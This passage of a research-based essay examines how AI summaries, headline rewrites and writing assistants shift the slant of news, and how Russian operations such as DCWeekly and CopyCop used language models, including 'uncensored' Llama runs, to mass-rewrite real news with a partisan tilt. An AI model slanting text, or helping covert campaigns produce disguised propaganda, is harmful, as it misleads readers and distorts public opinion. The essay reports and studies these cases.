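The browsers softened praise of Republicans almost twice as often as criticism of them. After reading 20 of the articles and their summaries, Xia and colleagues suggest two reasons, both based on how journalists write. The first is that praise often depends on framing or selective quotation, which a summary easily loses, while criticism tends to be the substance of an article. The second is that articles critical of Republicans usually concentrate on that criticism, while criticism of Democrats is often a side theme in an article that praises Republicans. Of the anti-Democratic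 articles, 27% were also pro-Republican, but only 14% of the anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

The first explanation isn't enough on its own, because it predicts that the browsers would also soften praise of Democrats much more often than criticism of them. But the rates were almost equal, at 34.9% for praise and 33.3% for criticism. Adding the second explanation resolves this, because criticism that is only a side theme is easy to drop. The two explanations together could account for most of the pattern in Chrome and Comet.

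Edge softened 53% of pro-Republican articles in its summaries, but only 37% of pro-Democratic ones. The ease of losing praise in a summary doesn't explain this gap, because it should affect both parties equally, as it roughly does in Chrome (40% against 38%) and Comet (31% against 30%). Comet wrote that one article "argues that blaming Trump" for something is misleading, while Edge wrote that the same article "discusses whether Trump is responsible". Edge also introduced its summary as "neutral" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles but only 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues accept that Edge may really be biased.

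They claim only that differences between the articles explain the asymmetry "at least partially", and 20 articles can't support a stronger claim. A stronger test would swap the parties' names in the same article and see whether the browser softens both versions equally. The LLM's stance labels are also imperfect. In a sample of 100 texts, they matched a human annotator's labels 82% of the time for Republicans and 92% for Democrats.

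### Why some texts drift to the middle and others to the extremes

The browsers and the money essays drifted towards neutrality, while GPT-5.4 turned moderate stances into strong ones. Tsirtsis and colleagues use a formula that explains part of the difference. It describes a model that pulls every text towards the same point:

$$f(x) = m\,x + (1 - m)\,\nu$$

Here x is the text's position from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and ν is the point the model treats as neutral. The number m, between 0 and 1, is the share of the original position that the rewrite keeps. Suppose m is 0.8 and ν is 0.7. A text strongly against the topic moves from 0.10 to 0.22, which looks like moderation. One mildly in favour moves from 0.60 to 0.62, which looks like a slight move to the extreme. The same pull toward ν can therefore produce either result, depending on which texts the researchers test. The two student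 essays fit this pattern, since the edits weakened the sceptic's case and strengthened the supporter's.

The formula can't explain why GPT-5.4 made both "agree" and "disagree" stronger, because that requires a shift away from the middle. The task is a more likely cause. A model asked to argue for a proposition in 100 words will probably list reasons and leave out doubts. A summariser reports somebody else's argument, usually in an impersonal tone that removes signs of the author's attitude. A model asked an open question, such as whether money leads to happiness, can easily present both sides.

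The rating scale also affects the results. Xia and colleagues used only three labels for stance towards a party (negative, neutral and positive), so the summary of a positive article couldn't be rated more positive than the original. The stance drift test used five labels, so it could detect exaggeration. The number of labels isn't the whole explanation, because Xia and colleagues also measured left–right slant on a five-point scale. On that scale, the number of texts rated very right-leaning fell from 199 articles to 140 summaries in Comet, 58 in Chrome and 30 in Edge.

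A summary can also remove an author's attitude and still sound harsher than the original. An MSNBC article took 20 paragraphs, with quotations from both sides, to explain why the government was unlikely to send out promised "dividend checks". The summaries opened with the claim that the payments would almost certainly never happen. Xia and colleagues found that 11.7% of articles that expressed no fear had summaries that expressed it, mostly because the summaries stated criticism or threats more directly and dropped hedges.

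Even a small pull may matter when many people use the same model. In the network model that Tsirtsis and colleagues built around their formula, people repeatedly average their own initial opinion with the posts they see. Suppose everyone gives their initial opinion the same weight λ, and has as much influence on others as others have on them. The final shift in average opinion is then the model's one-time shift multiplied by

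$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

With λ at 0.3 and m at 0.8, the multiplier is about 1.6. In simulations on a real Twitter network, where 60% of users passed their posts through gemma-3-12b-it, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-time shift. The simulated users are equations, though, and the result applies to real readers only if they absorb some of the opinions in the posts they see.

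## Do readers respond to the changed wording?

An equation determines how the users in that simulation change their opinions. Real readers may not notice a softened word, and they may trust a text more without changing their view of the issue. In the experiments so far, milder synonyms had no detectable effect on readers, while reframing whole headlines raised trust slightly. Outside the laboratory, a newswire's decision to stop using one phrase changed readers' policy views by less than a percentage point.

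### Softer synonyms in ten headlines

To find headlines that conservatives distrusted, Feroz and Kunst asked 121 conservatives to rate their trust in each of 20 recent MSNBC opinion headlines on a scale from 1 to 7. The experiments in *Can AI Debias the News?* used the ten headlines with the lowest average ratings, which ranged from 3.38 to 4.01.

In April 2025, 176 American conservatives read ten headlines. For each one, they saw either the original or o3-mini's version with milder synonyms, chosen at random. They then rated whether the headline was trustworthy, whether it told the whole story, and whether they would consider its perspective. At the end, they rated each headline for anti-conservative bias.

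In the second experiment, in July 2025, a new group of 176 conservatives and 172 liberals rated the reframed versions of the same headlines. The table shows how much their ratings differed from those of the originals, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The scales run from 1 to 7, except for bias against the reader's own side, which runs from 0 to 6.

| Rating | Softer synonyms, conservatives | Reframing, conservatives | Reframing, liberals |
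|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | +0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) | +0.37 (0.26 to 0.48) | +0.16 (0.05 to 0.27) |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | +0.15 (0.04 to 0.26) | +0.03 (−0.07 to 0.12) |
| Would consider its perspective | +0.04 (−0.08 to 0.16) | +0.32 (0.22 to 0.42) | +0.10 (0.00 to 0.20) |
| Biased against my side | −0.09 (−0.22 to 0.04) | −0.34 (−0.48 to −0.20) | +0.03 (−0.11 to 0.17) |

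The synonyms had no detectable effect on any rating. A tiny effect is still possible, but given the interval, a gain in trust of more than about 0.17 points is unlikely. Familiarity with the topic mattered far more, with readers one standard deviation more familiar with it giving trust ratings 0.87 points higher.

Readers can notice the difference when they compare both versions. A separate group of 100 conservatives who saw the headlines side by side rated the softened ones slightly less biased, at 59.4 out of 100 against 63.1. The readers in Gardiner and Dras's experiment, who clearly noticed one-word changes, had also scored both versions. But newspaper readers normally see only one version of a headline, so the first experiment is the better guide to what a word-swapping tool would achieve.

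### What reframing achieved

The reframed headlines raised conservatives' trust by 0.37 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation, judging by the spread of ratings in the pretest. That gain would move a typical headline from just below the middle of the scale to just above it. Readers who distrusted the media reacted most, perhaps because they had expected something worse. How strongly people identified with their political side made no detectable difference.

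Liberals trusted the new versions slightly more, although Feroz and Kunst had worried that the changes might backfire by seeming watered down to them. This is encouraging for an outlet that wants to reach people on the other political side, but the liberals were survey participants and may not have been loyal MSNBC viewers. Nobody has run the reverse test, with liberals reading reframed headlines from a conservative outlet.

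Different people rated the synonyms and the reframing, in separate experiments three months apart. But the two intervals for conservatives' trust don't overlap, so the reframing probably worked better.

Neither experiment measured whether anyone changed their mind about the issue. A conservative who finds the reframed Civil Rights Act headline more trustworthy may support the executive order as much as before. Readers also saw the headlines without the articles. Feroz and Kunst point out that the effect could shrink if the article kept the original headline's slant.

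### Did altered content buy the extra trust?

In the meaning checks on these headlines, raters reported a changed factual claim in 24.0% of judgements for the synonyms and 38.1% for the reframing. The edits that gained trust therefore also changed the headline's meaning more often.

Some of those changes would make almost any reader more trusting, because a hedged claim such as "could permit" is easier to believe than a flat accusation. That might also explain why liberals, who had no reason to object to the original's slant, trusted the new versions a little more. If so, readers trusted the new versions more because the message itself had become different and more modest.

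Feroz and Kunst accept that they can't rule out changes in meaning, but argue that such changes were not the main cause. Their evidence is a statistical control. They averaged the raters' scores for how similar in meaning the two versions of each headline were, and added that average to the analysis. In simplified form, the model is

$$\text{trust}_{ij} = \alpha + \beta R_{ij} + \gamma E_j$$

R is 1 if reader i saw the rewritten version of headline j and 0 if they saw the original. E is the similarity score for that pair, and β is the effect of rewriting. With E included, β stayed at 0.27 for all readers combined.

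The model would show that result whether or not altered content was responsible. E has the same value for the original and the rewrite, and which one a reader saw was random, so E can't explain a difference between them. Suppose five of the rewrites were faithful and gained no trust, while the other five altered the facts and gained 0.54 points each. Altered content would then explain the entire effect, yet β would still be about 0.27.

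A more informative model would add a term δRE to test whether the gain was larger for headlines whose meaning had changed more. With only ten pairs, the estimate would still be rough. The similarity score is also a weak measure of that change, as the raters' answers about factual claims showed.

The first experiment offers some support for Feroz and Kunst's view. The synonyms changed a claim in nearly a quarter of judgements but didn't increase readers' trust, so changing the content isn't enough by itself to make readers trust a text more. But the kind of change matters. Adding "could" makes an accusation easier to accept, whereas calling an executive order a "criticism" makes it unclear what happened without doing so.

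An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying tone and content independently. One version would keep the original accusation but use calm language, and another would keep the hostile language but weaken the accusation. If only the second version gained trust, the change in content would explain the gain.

### Simulated readers liked edits that people ignored

Feroz and Kunst also ran both experiments on simulated readers. For each human participant, they gave o3-mini that person's age, gender, race, questionnaire scores and familiarity with each topic. The model then rated the same versions of the headlines in that person's place.

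People did not respond to the softened headlines in the first experiment, but the simulated conservatives trusted them 0.27 points more and found them 0.44 points less biased. Five other OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, also showed clear effects on every rating. In the second experiment, o3-mini correctly predicted that reframing would help but overestimated how much. It predicted that conservatives would see 0.96 points less bias, but the actual reduction was 0.34.

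The models also wrongly predicted which readers would respond. All six predicted a stronger effect among people who identified closely with their political side, and three predicted a backfire among liberals, but neither happened. The errors did not shrink in newer models, and GPT-5 overestimated the effect more than any other model on three of the four ratings.

This is a problem for any system that evaluates its own neutralisation. A developer might have a model rewrite a headline until simulated readers rate it better. That system would have accepted the synonyms as a success, even though they changed some of the claims and did not improve real readers' responses.

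Using a different model as the grader may not help. The other five models made the same mistake about edits that o3-mini had written, though all six came from one company. The models seem to give too much weight to charged words and too little to the subject. Familiarity with the topic raised people's trust ratings by 0.87 points but o3-mini's by only 0.03. A developer could still use simulated readers to choose which rewrites to test on people, since the models did predict a larger effect from reframing than from synonyms.

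### Summaries that pick a side

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) directly measured opinions about issues rather than trust in headlines. They showed 2,004 American adults a page of mock search results about one of four disputed health topics, such as raw milk or fluoride in drinking water. Every page on a topic had the same 12 results, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral.

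Some pages also had a 100-word summary of those results, written by GPT-4o, which had been told to stress only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries added no information, yet people who saw a summary of benefits were 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point attitude scale than people who saw no summary, and people who saw a summary of harms were 0.40 points less favourable. Both effects are about a quarter of a standard deviation.

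Effects on what people planned to do and which policies they supported were weaker, and were clear only for summaries of harms. Placing the summary at the top of the page affected attitudes but not plans or policy support.

Checking each summary against the search results would reveal few problems, because every claim has a source on the page. The slant comes from what the summary leaves out. The summaries influenced people even though the omitted facts were visible a few lines further down.

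Ordinary search tools aren't told to be one-sided, so the experiment shows only what a strongly slanted summary can do. But public tools do produce some slanted summaries. Xia and colleagues found that browser summaries of politically neutral immigration articles leaned left in 10% of cases and right in 2%.

### Assistants that change the writer's opinion

A slanted tool can also influence the person using it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers set up to argue one side. Independent judges found that the assistant affected the opinions in the posts. The assistant also shifted the writers' answers in a survey afterwards.

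That assistant was deliberately biased. *Reactive Writers* (2026) argues that studying such an extreme case can reveal processes that are harder to observe in ordinary tools. Even an assistant with no intended opinion has to choose which examples and arguments to suggest.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary assistants. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a version based on the person's paragraph, their bullet points or only their rating of the proposal. Writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own.

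Other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident. The writers also seemed less angry. The overall distortion was about half as large when the model had the writer's full paragraph to rewrite.

Most of the writers said they would not want AI to make their views look more extreme, yet they approved text that did so. Warning a new group about this beforehand did not change how often they edited or which version they preferred. Writers' approval is therefore weak evidence that a rewrite has kept their position.

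Röttger and colleagues next tested whether the paragraphs changed readers' opinions. They asked 7,996 people how much they agreed with a proposal before and after reading about it. The AI versions moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than the writers' own versions did. Almost all of this difference came from paragraphs that the AI had distorted heavily, which had an advantage of 2.87 points. Paragraphs with little distortion had no detectable advantage.

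Röttger and colleagues conclude that the extra persuasion comes specifically from distortion. This is hard to establish with their measure, which counts greater clarity and informativeness as distortion, along with a more extreme stance. They also found more distortion where the human paragraph was weaker. A weak paragraph gives a model more to change and is probably less persuasive to begin with, so part of the 2.87 points may reflect poor originals. The result therefore doesn't show that a more extreme position is more persuasive.

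### A newswire drops a phrase

All these experiments used people who had agreed to take part in a study, but some researchers have tested wording on people who were following the news. Saveski, Beeferman and colleagues (2021), in *Engaging Politically Diverse Audiences on Social Media*, ran ten advertising experiments on Twitter for the American documentary series *Frontline*. In seven, the tweet their model chose drew a more even mix of left- and right-leaning users than the alternative. But the tweets in each pair were different texts about the same film, so the effect could come from their content as easily as from their tone.

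The best evidence on a single change of wording comes from a study of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose articles many American newspapers reprint almost unchanged. In April 2013 the AP banned the term "illegal immigrant", which it had previously recommended. *Persuasion through Slanted Language* (Djourelova, 2023) used the ban to test whether slanted language affects readers' views on policy.

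Every newspaper could react to the ban, but those that printed a lot of AP copy changed the most. Djourelova compared opinion before and after the ban in counties whose local papers relied on the AP to different degrees. A simplified version of the model is

$$\text{support}_{ict} = \beta\,(\text{after}_t \times \text{AP}_c) + \text{county}_c + \text{year}_t + \text{controls}$$

The left side is whether person i in county c wanted more border security in year t. AP is how much the local papers relied on the agency, on a roughly logarithmic scale. The county term removes lasting differences between counties, and the year term removes national changes in opinion. β is the extra change in support for border security in counties with more AP copy.

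Djourelova's *Online Appendix* (2023) uses 192,072 survey responses from 2,143 counties and estimates that support for border security falls by 0.47 percentage points for each additional unit of AP reliance (β = −0.0047). An increase of one standard deviation, or 1.62 units, therefore lowers support by about 0.8 percentage points. That is roughly 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats, according to the American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023).

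Several checks support the finding. Reliance on Reuters, an agency that didn't change its wording in 2013, had no such effect. Opinions on abortion, gay marriage and seven other subjects didn't change, and neither did voting. The effect was stronger among moderates and in places with fewer immigrants. An earlier version of the study, Djourelova's *Media Persuasion through Slanted Language* (2020), found that the effect came from frequent readers, as one would expect if the newspapers caused it.

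The effect is surprisingly large for the amount of wording that changed. The appendix estimates that support fell by 0.45 points for each one-point fall in the share of local immigration articles using the term. At that rate, a fall of less than two points in the share would produce an effect of 0.8 points. Readers may also have encountered the new wording on websites and broadcasts that use AP copy, which are not included in the measure of local newspapers.

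The ban wasn't a pure change of wording either. The term disappeared largely because AP articles stopped referring directly to legal status, not because they used a milder synonym. Djourelova's appendix collects survey experiments in which researchers made one change or the other:

| Wording compared with "illegal immigrants" | What changed | Effect on negative or restrictive views |
|---|---|---|
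| "Undocumented immigrants", in four studies | The label | None in two studies, 8.1% and 9.1% lower in the others |
| "Immigrants", in one study | The reference to legal status is gone | 29.1% lower |

The last two percentages, 9.1% and 29.1%, come from the same research team, so differences between laboratories are unlikely to explain the gap. Leaving out the legal status had about three times the effect of relabelling it. Respondents who read only "immigrants" were probably thinking of a different and larger group. The AP study may also have partly measured the effect of telling readers less.

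### Why a headline test and years of news can disagree

The synonym experiment tested whether people trusted a headline they had just read, while the AP study examined people's answers about a policy months or years after the wording changed. Because they measured different things, neither study proves whether single words matter in general.

Sample size is part of the explanation. Suppose researchers wanted an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the AP study's 0.8-point effect, when about 55% of people support the policy. The usual formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

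$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.55 \times 0.45}{0.008^2} \approx 61{,}000$$

An experiment with 176 people has no hope of finding an effect that small, even though it might matter in a close vote.

Repetition can also build up an effect. Let ε be the shift in opinion from one exposure, and ρ the share of earlier shifts that survives until the next. After many exposures the total approaches

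$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\rho}$$

If each article moves a reader by 0.02 points on a 100-point scale and 98% of the accumulated shift lasts until the next article, the total shift approaches one point over many articles. If only half lasts, the total never exceeds 0.04 points. A one-off test measures the shift from a single article but not how much of it lasts.

For the same reason, a one-off test can overstate the effect. Participants in the search experiment typically finished in under five minutes, so their answers show the effect only shortly after they read the summary. If a three-point shift halved every week, it would be below 0.1 points after five weeks. In ordinary life, readers also see the old wording in other outlets, which may cancel some of the effect.

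Djourelova's yearly estimates fit a delayed effect better than a steadily growing one. Compared with 2012, support for border security in a county with one standard deviation more AP reliance was only 0.3 points lower in 2013, which could be chance. It was 1.2 points lower in 2014, 0.8 in 2016 and 1.4 in 2017.

Readers also talk to one another, and an experiment on isolated individuals can't measure the effect of those conversations. Firsin (2026), in *Social networks and spread of immigration attitudes*, found that attitudes to immigrants also improved in places with many Facebook ties to the counties most affected by the AP's ban. If opinion moved in the comparison counties too, the 0.8 points would understate the ban's total effect.

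## Where is such rewriting already used on news and opinion?

The Associated Press openly changed the wording of its own articles. Since 2023, a Russian influence operation has secretly used a language model to rewrite real news articles by other people with a partisan slant, and has published the results on websites that pose as American or European news outlets. Other rewriting happens openly. Elon Musk's online encyclopedia reworks Wikipedia, Google has tested AI versions of publishers' headlines, and some newsrooms use software that flags or labels bias.

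### DCWeekly before and after AI

DCWeekly.org posed as an American news site with invented journalists. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian operation. The Clemson team had already saved almost everything on the site. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed the 22,889 articles it posted between April and November 2023, a period in which it switched from copying articles to rewriting them.

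Until 20 September 2023, the site copied stories word for word, at most replacing the original outlet's name with its own. The stories came largely from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that date, most stories came from Fox News and Russian state media, and searches for their exact wording found no matches. Wack and colleagues could still trace many of them to articles published elsewhere on the same day with the same facts, people, quotations and pictures.

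The operators also forgot to delete some of the model's notes to them. One article named OpenAI's GPT-3 as its author. Notes in others mentioned a cynical tone towards NATO and the US government, or a preference for Republicans over Democrats, so the operators had evidently asked for a slant as well as new wording. Some notes explained why a story had scored well for importance, which suggests that a model also helped choose what to rewrite.

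After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during a busy period earlier in the year. Wack and colleagues chose that period because output had fallen in the two months before the switch, and a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the increase. They can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time.

They also conclude that the site covered a wider range of subjects. One of their measures is entropy:

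$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

Here pᵢ is the share of an article that a statistical model assigns to the i-th of 28 topics. The average H rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But H measures the mix of topics within one article, so a site with 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would average zero. The change of sources is better evidence of broader coverage, because Fox News covers more subjects than a few hyperpartisan sites do, and a model could now add the slant the operators wanted.

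Wack and colleagues used an entailment model to score how strongly each article supported statements such as "The text mentions guns". Between June and October 2023, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. The increases remained sizeable after the researchers accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The operators may have wanted more stories about crime, or the new method may have produced them by accident.

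To test how persuasive the site's articles were, Wack and colleagues picked 20 about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. They asked 880 American adults how far they agreed with an article's main claim after reading it. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the website equally credible in both periods.

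The operators more than doubled their output with no measurable loss of persuasiveness. But the experiment doesn't show how much the added slant contributed to that persuasiveness, because it compared the rewrites with older articles that were already partisan, not with their source articles. Showing one group the source and another the rewrite would measure the effect of the slant directly.

### CopyCop: from twelve sites to three hundred

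Exposure didn't stop the operation. *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), a report by the security company Recorded Future, describes twelve websites with close technical ties to DCWeekly. Recorded Future calls the network CopyCop, while others call it Storm-1516. By March 2024 its sites, with names such as the Miami Chronicle and The Boston Times, had published more than 19,000 articles, not counting DCWeekly's. New articles typically appeared every hour, which suggests that software did much of the publishing.

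The operators took articles from outlets as different as Fox News, Al Jazeera and the French newspaper La Croix. As at DCWeekly, careless editing exposed them. More than 90 articles on one site still contained the same request to slant the text against the policies of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Image files on other articles had Russian names that matched headlines from the news site Gazeta.ru.

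By June 2024, the network was publishing altered copies within 24 hours of the originals, under the names of more than 1,000 invented journalists, and leaving fewer traces of AI, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders*. The following month, *Operation targets French snap elections using AI-generated content*, by the disinformation research group DFRLab, described sites that rewrote articles from a more conservative viewpoint before France's parliamentary elections. DFRLab thought the sites could belong to the same network.

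The network then grew quickly. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports about 300 new sites that year, including 94 aimed at Germany and at least 141 that posed as French news outlets. The operators had probably stopped relying on Western AI companies, which could close their accounts, and seem to have run "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama 3, a model anyone can download, on their own servers. Removing a model's restrictions can make it worse at following instructions, which may explain why stray messages from the model kept appearing in articles. A developer can also train a model to tilt its output on chosen subjects, and the network's suspected operator has said he asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to use in such training.

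That operator is John Mark Dougan, a former American sheriff's deputy who lives in Russia. In November 2026, hackers published data from his computers. Bernhard and Hock (2026) report in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* that a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, financed his work. An associate whom earlier media reports had linked to Russian military intelligence regularly sent him proof of payment for the fake websites in 2022 and 2023. Their longer German account, *"Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront"* (2026), explains that the data also include a simulation of Dougan's own program for spreading AI-assisted articles in bulk. Bernhard and Hock checked samples of the data against other records where they could, and one person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in the data. Their source told them the data were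 incomplete.

The EU imposed sanctions on Dougan in 2025, but the network was still active in 2026, when it tried to stir up voters before two German state elections. Dougan may now be less useful to the network. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) reports messages from the same leak in which he complains about his meagre earnings and Russian internet censorship, and threatens to move to Belarus.

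### Why rewrite real news instead of inventing it?

A language model can invent a news story as easily as it can rewrite one, but a real story has names, dates and quotations that readers can check. Suppose a propaganda site published the partisan version of the council story, in which the council votes to "rip away" a shelter's "lifeline". Anyone who looked up the vote would find that it was 6–3, as reported. An invented story would give fact-checkers a definite claim to disprove, but they would have trouble calling this article false, even though its wording blames the council.

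The operators of DCWeekly mixed the rewritten news with more than a dozen entirely fictional stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one that accused President Volodymyr Zelensky of buying luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten news served mainly to make the site look like a working newsroom. A reader who checked the site's other articles would have found recognisable news.

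Rewriting also makes copies harder to find. A publisher can find a word-for-word copy by searching for one of its sentences, but has to match a rewrite by its facts, its pictures or the time it appeared. That takes longer, though it worked for many of DCWeekly's stories. Translated copies are even harder to find, since an English-speaking reader is unlikely to recognise an article from La Croix.

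Rewriting may also appeal to campaigns that post one message repeatedly. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes such campaigns, which can work because people tend to find a claim more believable after seeing it several times. Identical posts are easy to recognise as a campaign, but if each copy is worded differently, the claim may seem to come from several independent sources.

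Propagandists sometimes want neutral language. In June 2025, a CopyCop site published an "exclusive" about a huge planned Russian attack on Ukraine, supposedly based on leaked NATO intelligence. A leftover note from the model described the article's tone as "objective and factual". Neutral wording can make a doubtful claim look like ordinary reporting, so readers who judge articles by their tone may trust a neutral article more than an angry one.

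### Did anyone read it?

Most of the rewritten articles seem to have attracted little attention. Recorded Future (2024) found in June that few people were sharing them on social media, and judged them unlikely to affect elections as much as the network's targeted stories, which people had prepared. Of 35 websites for American readers that the company found in April 2025, only six had carried the network's own stories or received any mention on social media. The other 29 had only republished rewritten news.

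Meta called another network, Doppelganger, the most persistent covert Russian operation it had seen since 2017, but found that its fake news outlets also drew little interest from real users, CyberScoop reported. These findings concern sharing on social media, so they could miss people who reached the sites through a search engine. Still, a site with no social media presence and an unfamiliar name has few other ways to build an audience.

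The network's targeted stories did much better. In April 2024, one of its sites claimed that Zelensky had bought Highgrove House, the English country house associated with King Charles. One social media post about it got more than 250,000 views within 24 hours. In 2025, Recorded Future still described CopyCop's impact as significant because of such stories, which pro-Russian influencers regularly promote. Views don't measure belief, but the contrast suggests that rewritten news was mostly useful as cover for invented news.

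Propagandists can avoid having to build an audience by placing their articles in outlets that already have one. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes two operations that did this using ChatGPT and fictitious journalists. OpenAI rated their severity at 4 and 5 on a six-point scale, the first time it had reported operations it considered high-impact.

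A website that almost nobody visits could also influence people if a chatbot uses it to answer their questions. For the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects that mainstream news organisations hardly cover. On contested subjects, both models repeated disputed or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their 128 answers. The rate for everyday questions is probably much lower, because the researchers chose subjects on which the models would find few other sources.

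### Grokipedia's version of Wikipedia

Musk launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, with articles written by his company's language model, Grok. Much of it is reworked from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56% of the articles examined were derived from Wikipedia and carried its Creative Commons licence, which lets others adapt a text. These articles were on average 90% similar to Wikipedia's versions, compared with 77% for articles without the licence.

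The licence notice names the article's source but doesn't list the changes, and a similarity score can't show whether the facts stayed the same.

The choice of sources changed more visibly. Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but a larger share were unreliable by the standards of Wikipedia's editors and an independent rating of websites. It cited the Nazi website Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. Those numbers are tiny for an encyclopedia, but they suggest that nobody was screening out such sites.

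Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, summarise earlier research that found mostly left-leaning framing in both encyclopedias, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently further to the right. The two earlier studies of ideology were small, covering 6 and 395 pairs of articles. Other comparisons found that Grokipedia differs most from Wikipedia on political and controversial subjects. Vlahos and colleagues suggest that its developers may have paid particular attention to these subjects. The pattern could also arise without such attention, because almost any rewrite would probably change an article on abortion more than one on a chemical element, where the wording leaves less room for judgement.

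A single left–right average could also miss part of the change. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, conclude that Grokipedia makes the American political spectrum wider. If a rewrite made every Democrat seem two points further left and every Republican two points further right, the parties would seem four points further apart, but with equal numbers of each, the average wouldn't change.

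Many of Grokipedia's documented errors have nothing to do with slant. The journalist Bill Adair found many mistakes in its articles about him, but also credited it with finding obscure details (*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, 2026). Other errors came from neglect. Techdirt's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) reported in August that the site had stopped updating in April 2026 without telling its readers.

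Grokipedia began accepting edits again around the end of September. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, then checked its pages on ten countries whose leaders had changed since April and found that eight named the wrong head of government. The page on the United Kingdom still listed Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Wikipedia's volunteers had corrected their page the day he took over. A rewrite that was faithful when Grok produced it can become false if nobody updates it.

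### Headlines that Google rewrites

Readers ask for browser summaries and can usually still see the original article on the screen. In late 2025, some users of Google Discover, a personalised news feed on phones, began to see AI-written headlines they hadn't asked for in place of the publishers' own. Google called the change a small test to help people grasp articles more quickly.

Some of the new headlines were wrong. The Decoder cites an article on the technology site Ars Technica about Valve's Steam Machine, a games computer. The original headline warned readers not to expect it to be priced like a games console. Google changed the headline to "Steam Machine price revealed", which implies that the article gives the price. The Decoder calls Google's version inaccurate.

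Another original headline reported that one AMD graphics card had outsold a whole series of Nvidia cards at a popular German retailer. Google shortened this to "AMD GPU tops Nvidia", which leaves out the retailer and the fact that the comparison was about sales, so a reader could think the card was faster. A similar cut in political news could make a candidate's lead in one town look like a lead in the election.

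Readers were unlikely to know who wrote these headlines. According to MobileSyrup (2025), Discover showed an AI label only to people who tapped "See more", and it was unclear whether the label applied to the headline, the summary or both. A reader who felt misled would probably blame the publisher.

By March 2026 Google was also testing rewritten headlines in its main search results. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Google's AI-Generated Headlines in Search Results Spark Misinformation Concerns* (2026), cites complaints from publishers and journalists that some of the new headlines changed an article's meaning. TechRepublic's *Google's AI Is Rewriting Headlines* notes that the search results gave readers no sign of the change. The title in a search result often differs from the headline on the article, but the publisher normally writes both.

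These examples are only the ones journalists noticed, so they don't show how often Google's headlines were wrong. But even a low error rate would matter, because many people read a headline and never open the article. Columbia Journalism Review describes the tests as part of a broader trend of Google repackaging news without involving its publishers. An editor could carefully choose a fair verb for a headline about a court ruling, and Google's software could replace it without the editor knowing.

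### Bias checkers in the newsroom

Publishers also use such software on their own journalism. LexisNexis built a set of AI tools for Law360, an American legal news service it owns. According to beSpacific's *Law360 mandates reporters use AI "bias" detection on all stories*, one of them rates a draft's overall bias and picks out lines that an editor should make more "impartial". Its use was optional until May 2025, when the editor-in-chief, Anne Urda, made the AI tools mandatory for all stories. *Law360 stories now must go through AI-powered "bias" tool* (Roush, 2025) lists "applying a neutral voice to copy" among the required uses.

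The mandate followed an executive's complaint that the newsroom's coverage of the Trump administration was biased, according to the summary *Law360 Implements AI 'Bias' Detection Mandate for Reporters*. This doesn't make the tool's suggestions wrong, but it gives reporters reason to ask whose idea of neutrality they are following. For example, "unprecedented" is accurate for a court order that is the first of its kind, even if the government would prefer a milder word.

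The journalists' union opposed the order and wanted the tool to remain voluntary. On its campaign page, *Tell Law360 That You Want To Read News Produced By Humans*, the labour federation NYC CLC complains that the checker often flags quotations from sources and court filings as biased. The page presents one side of a workplace dispute and gives no error rate. But the weakness it describes is serious in a legal newsroom, where reporters often quote people who accuse each other of wrongdoing. A lawsuit is meant to present one side's case, so a reporter who softened its language would misreport it.

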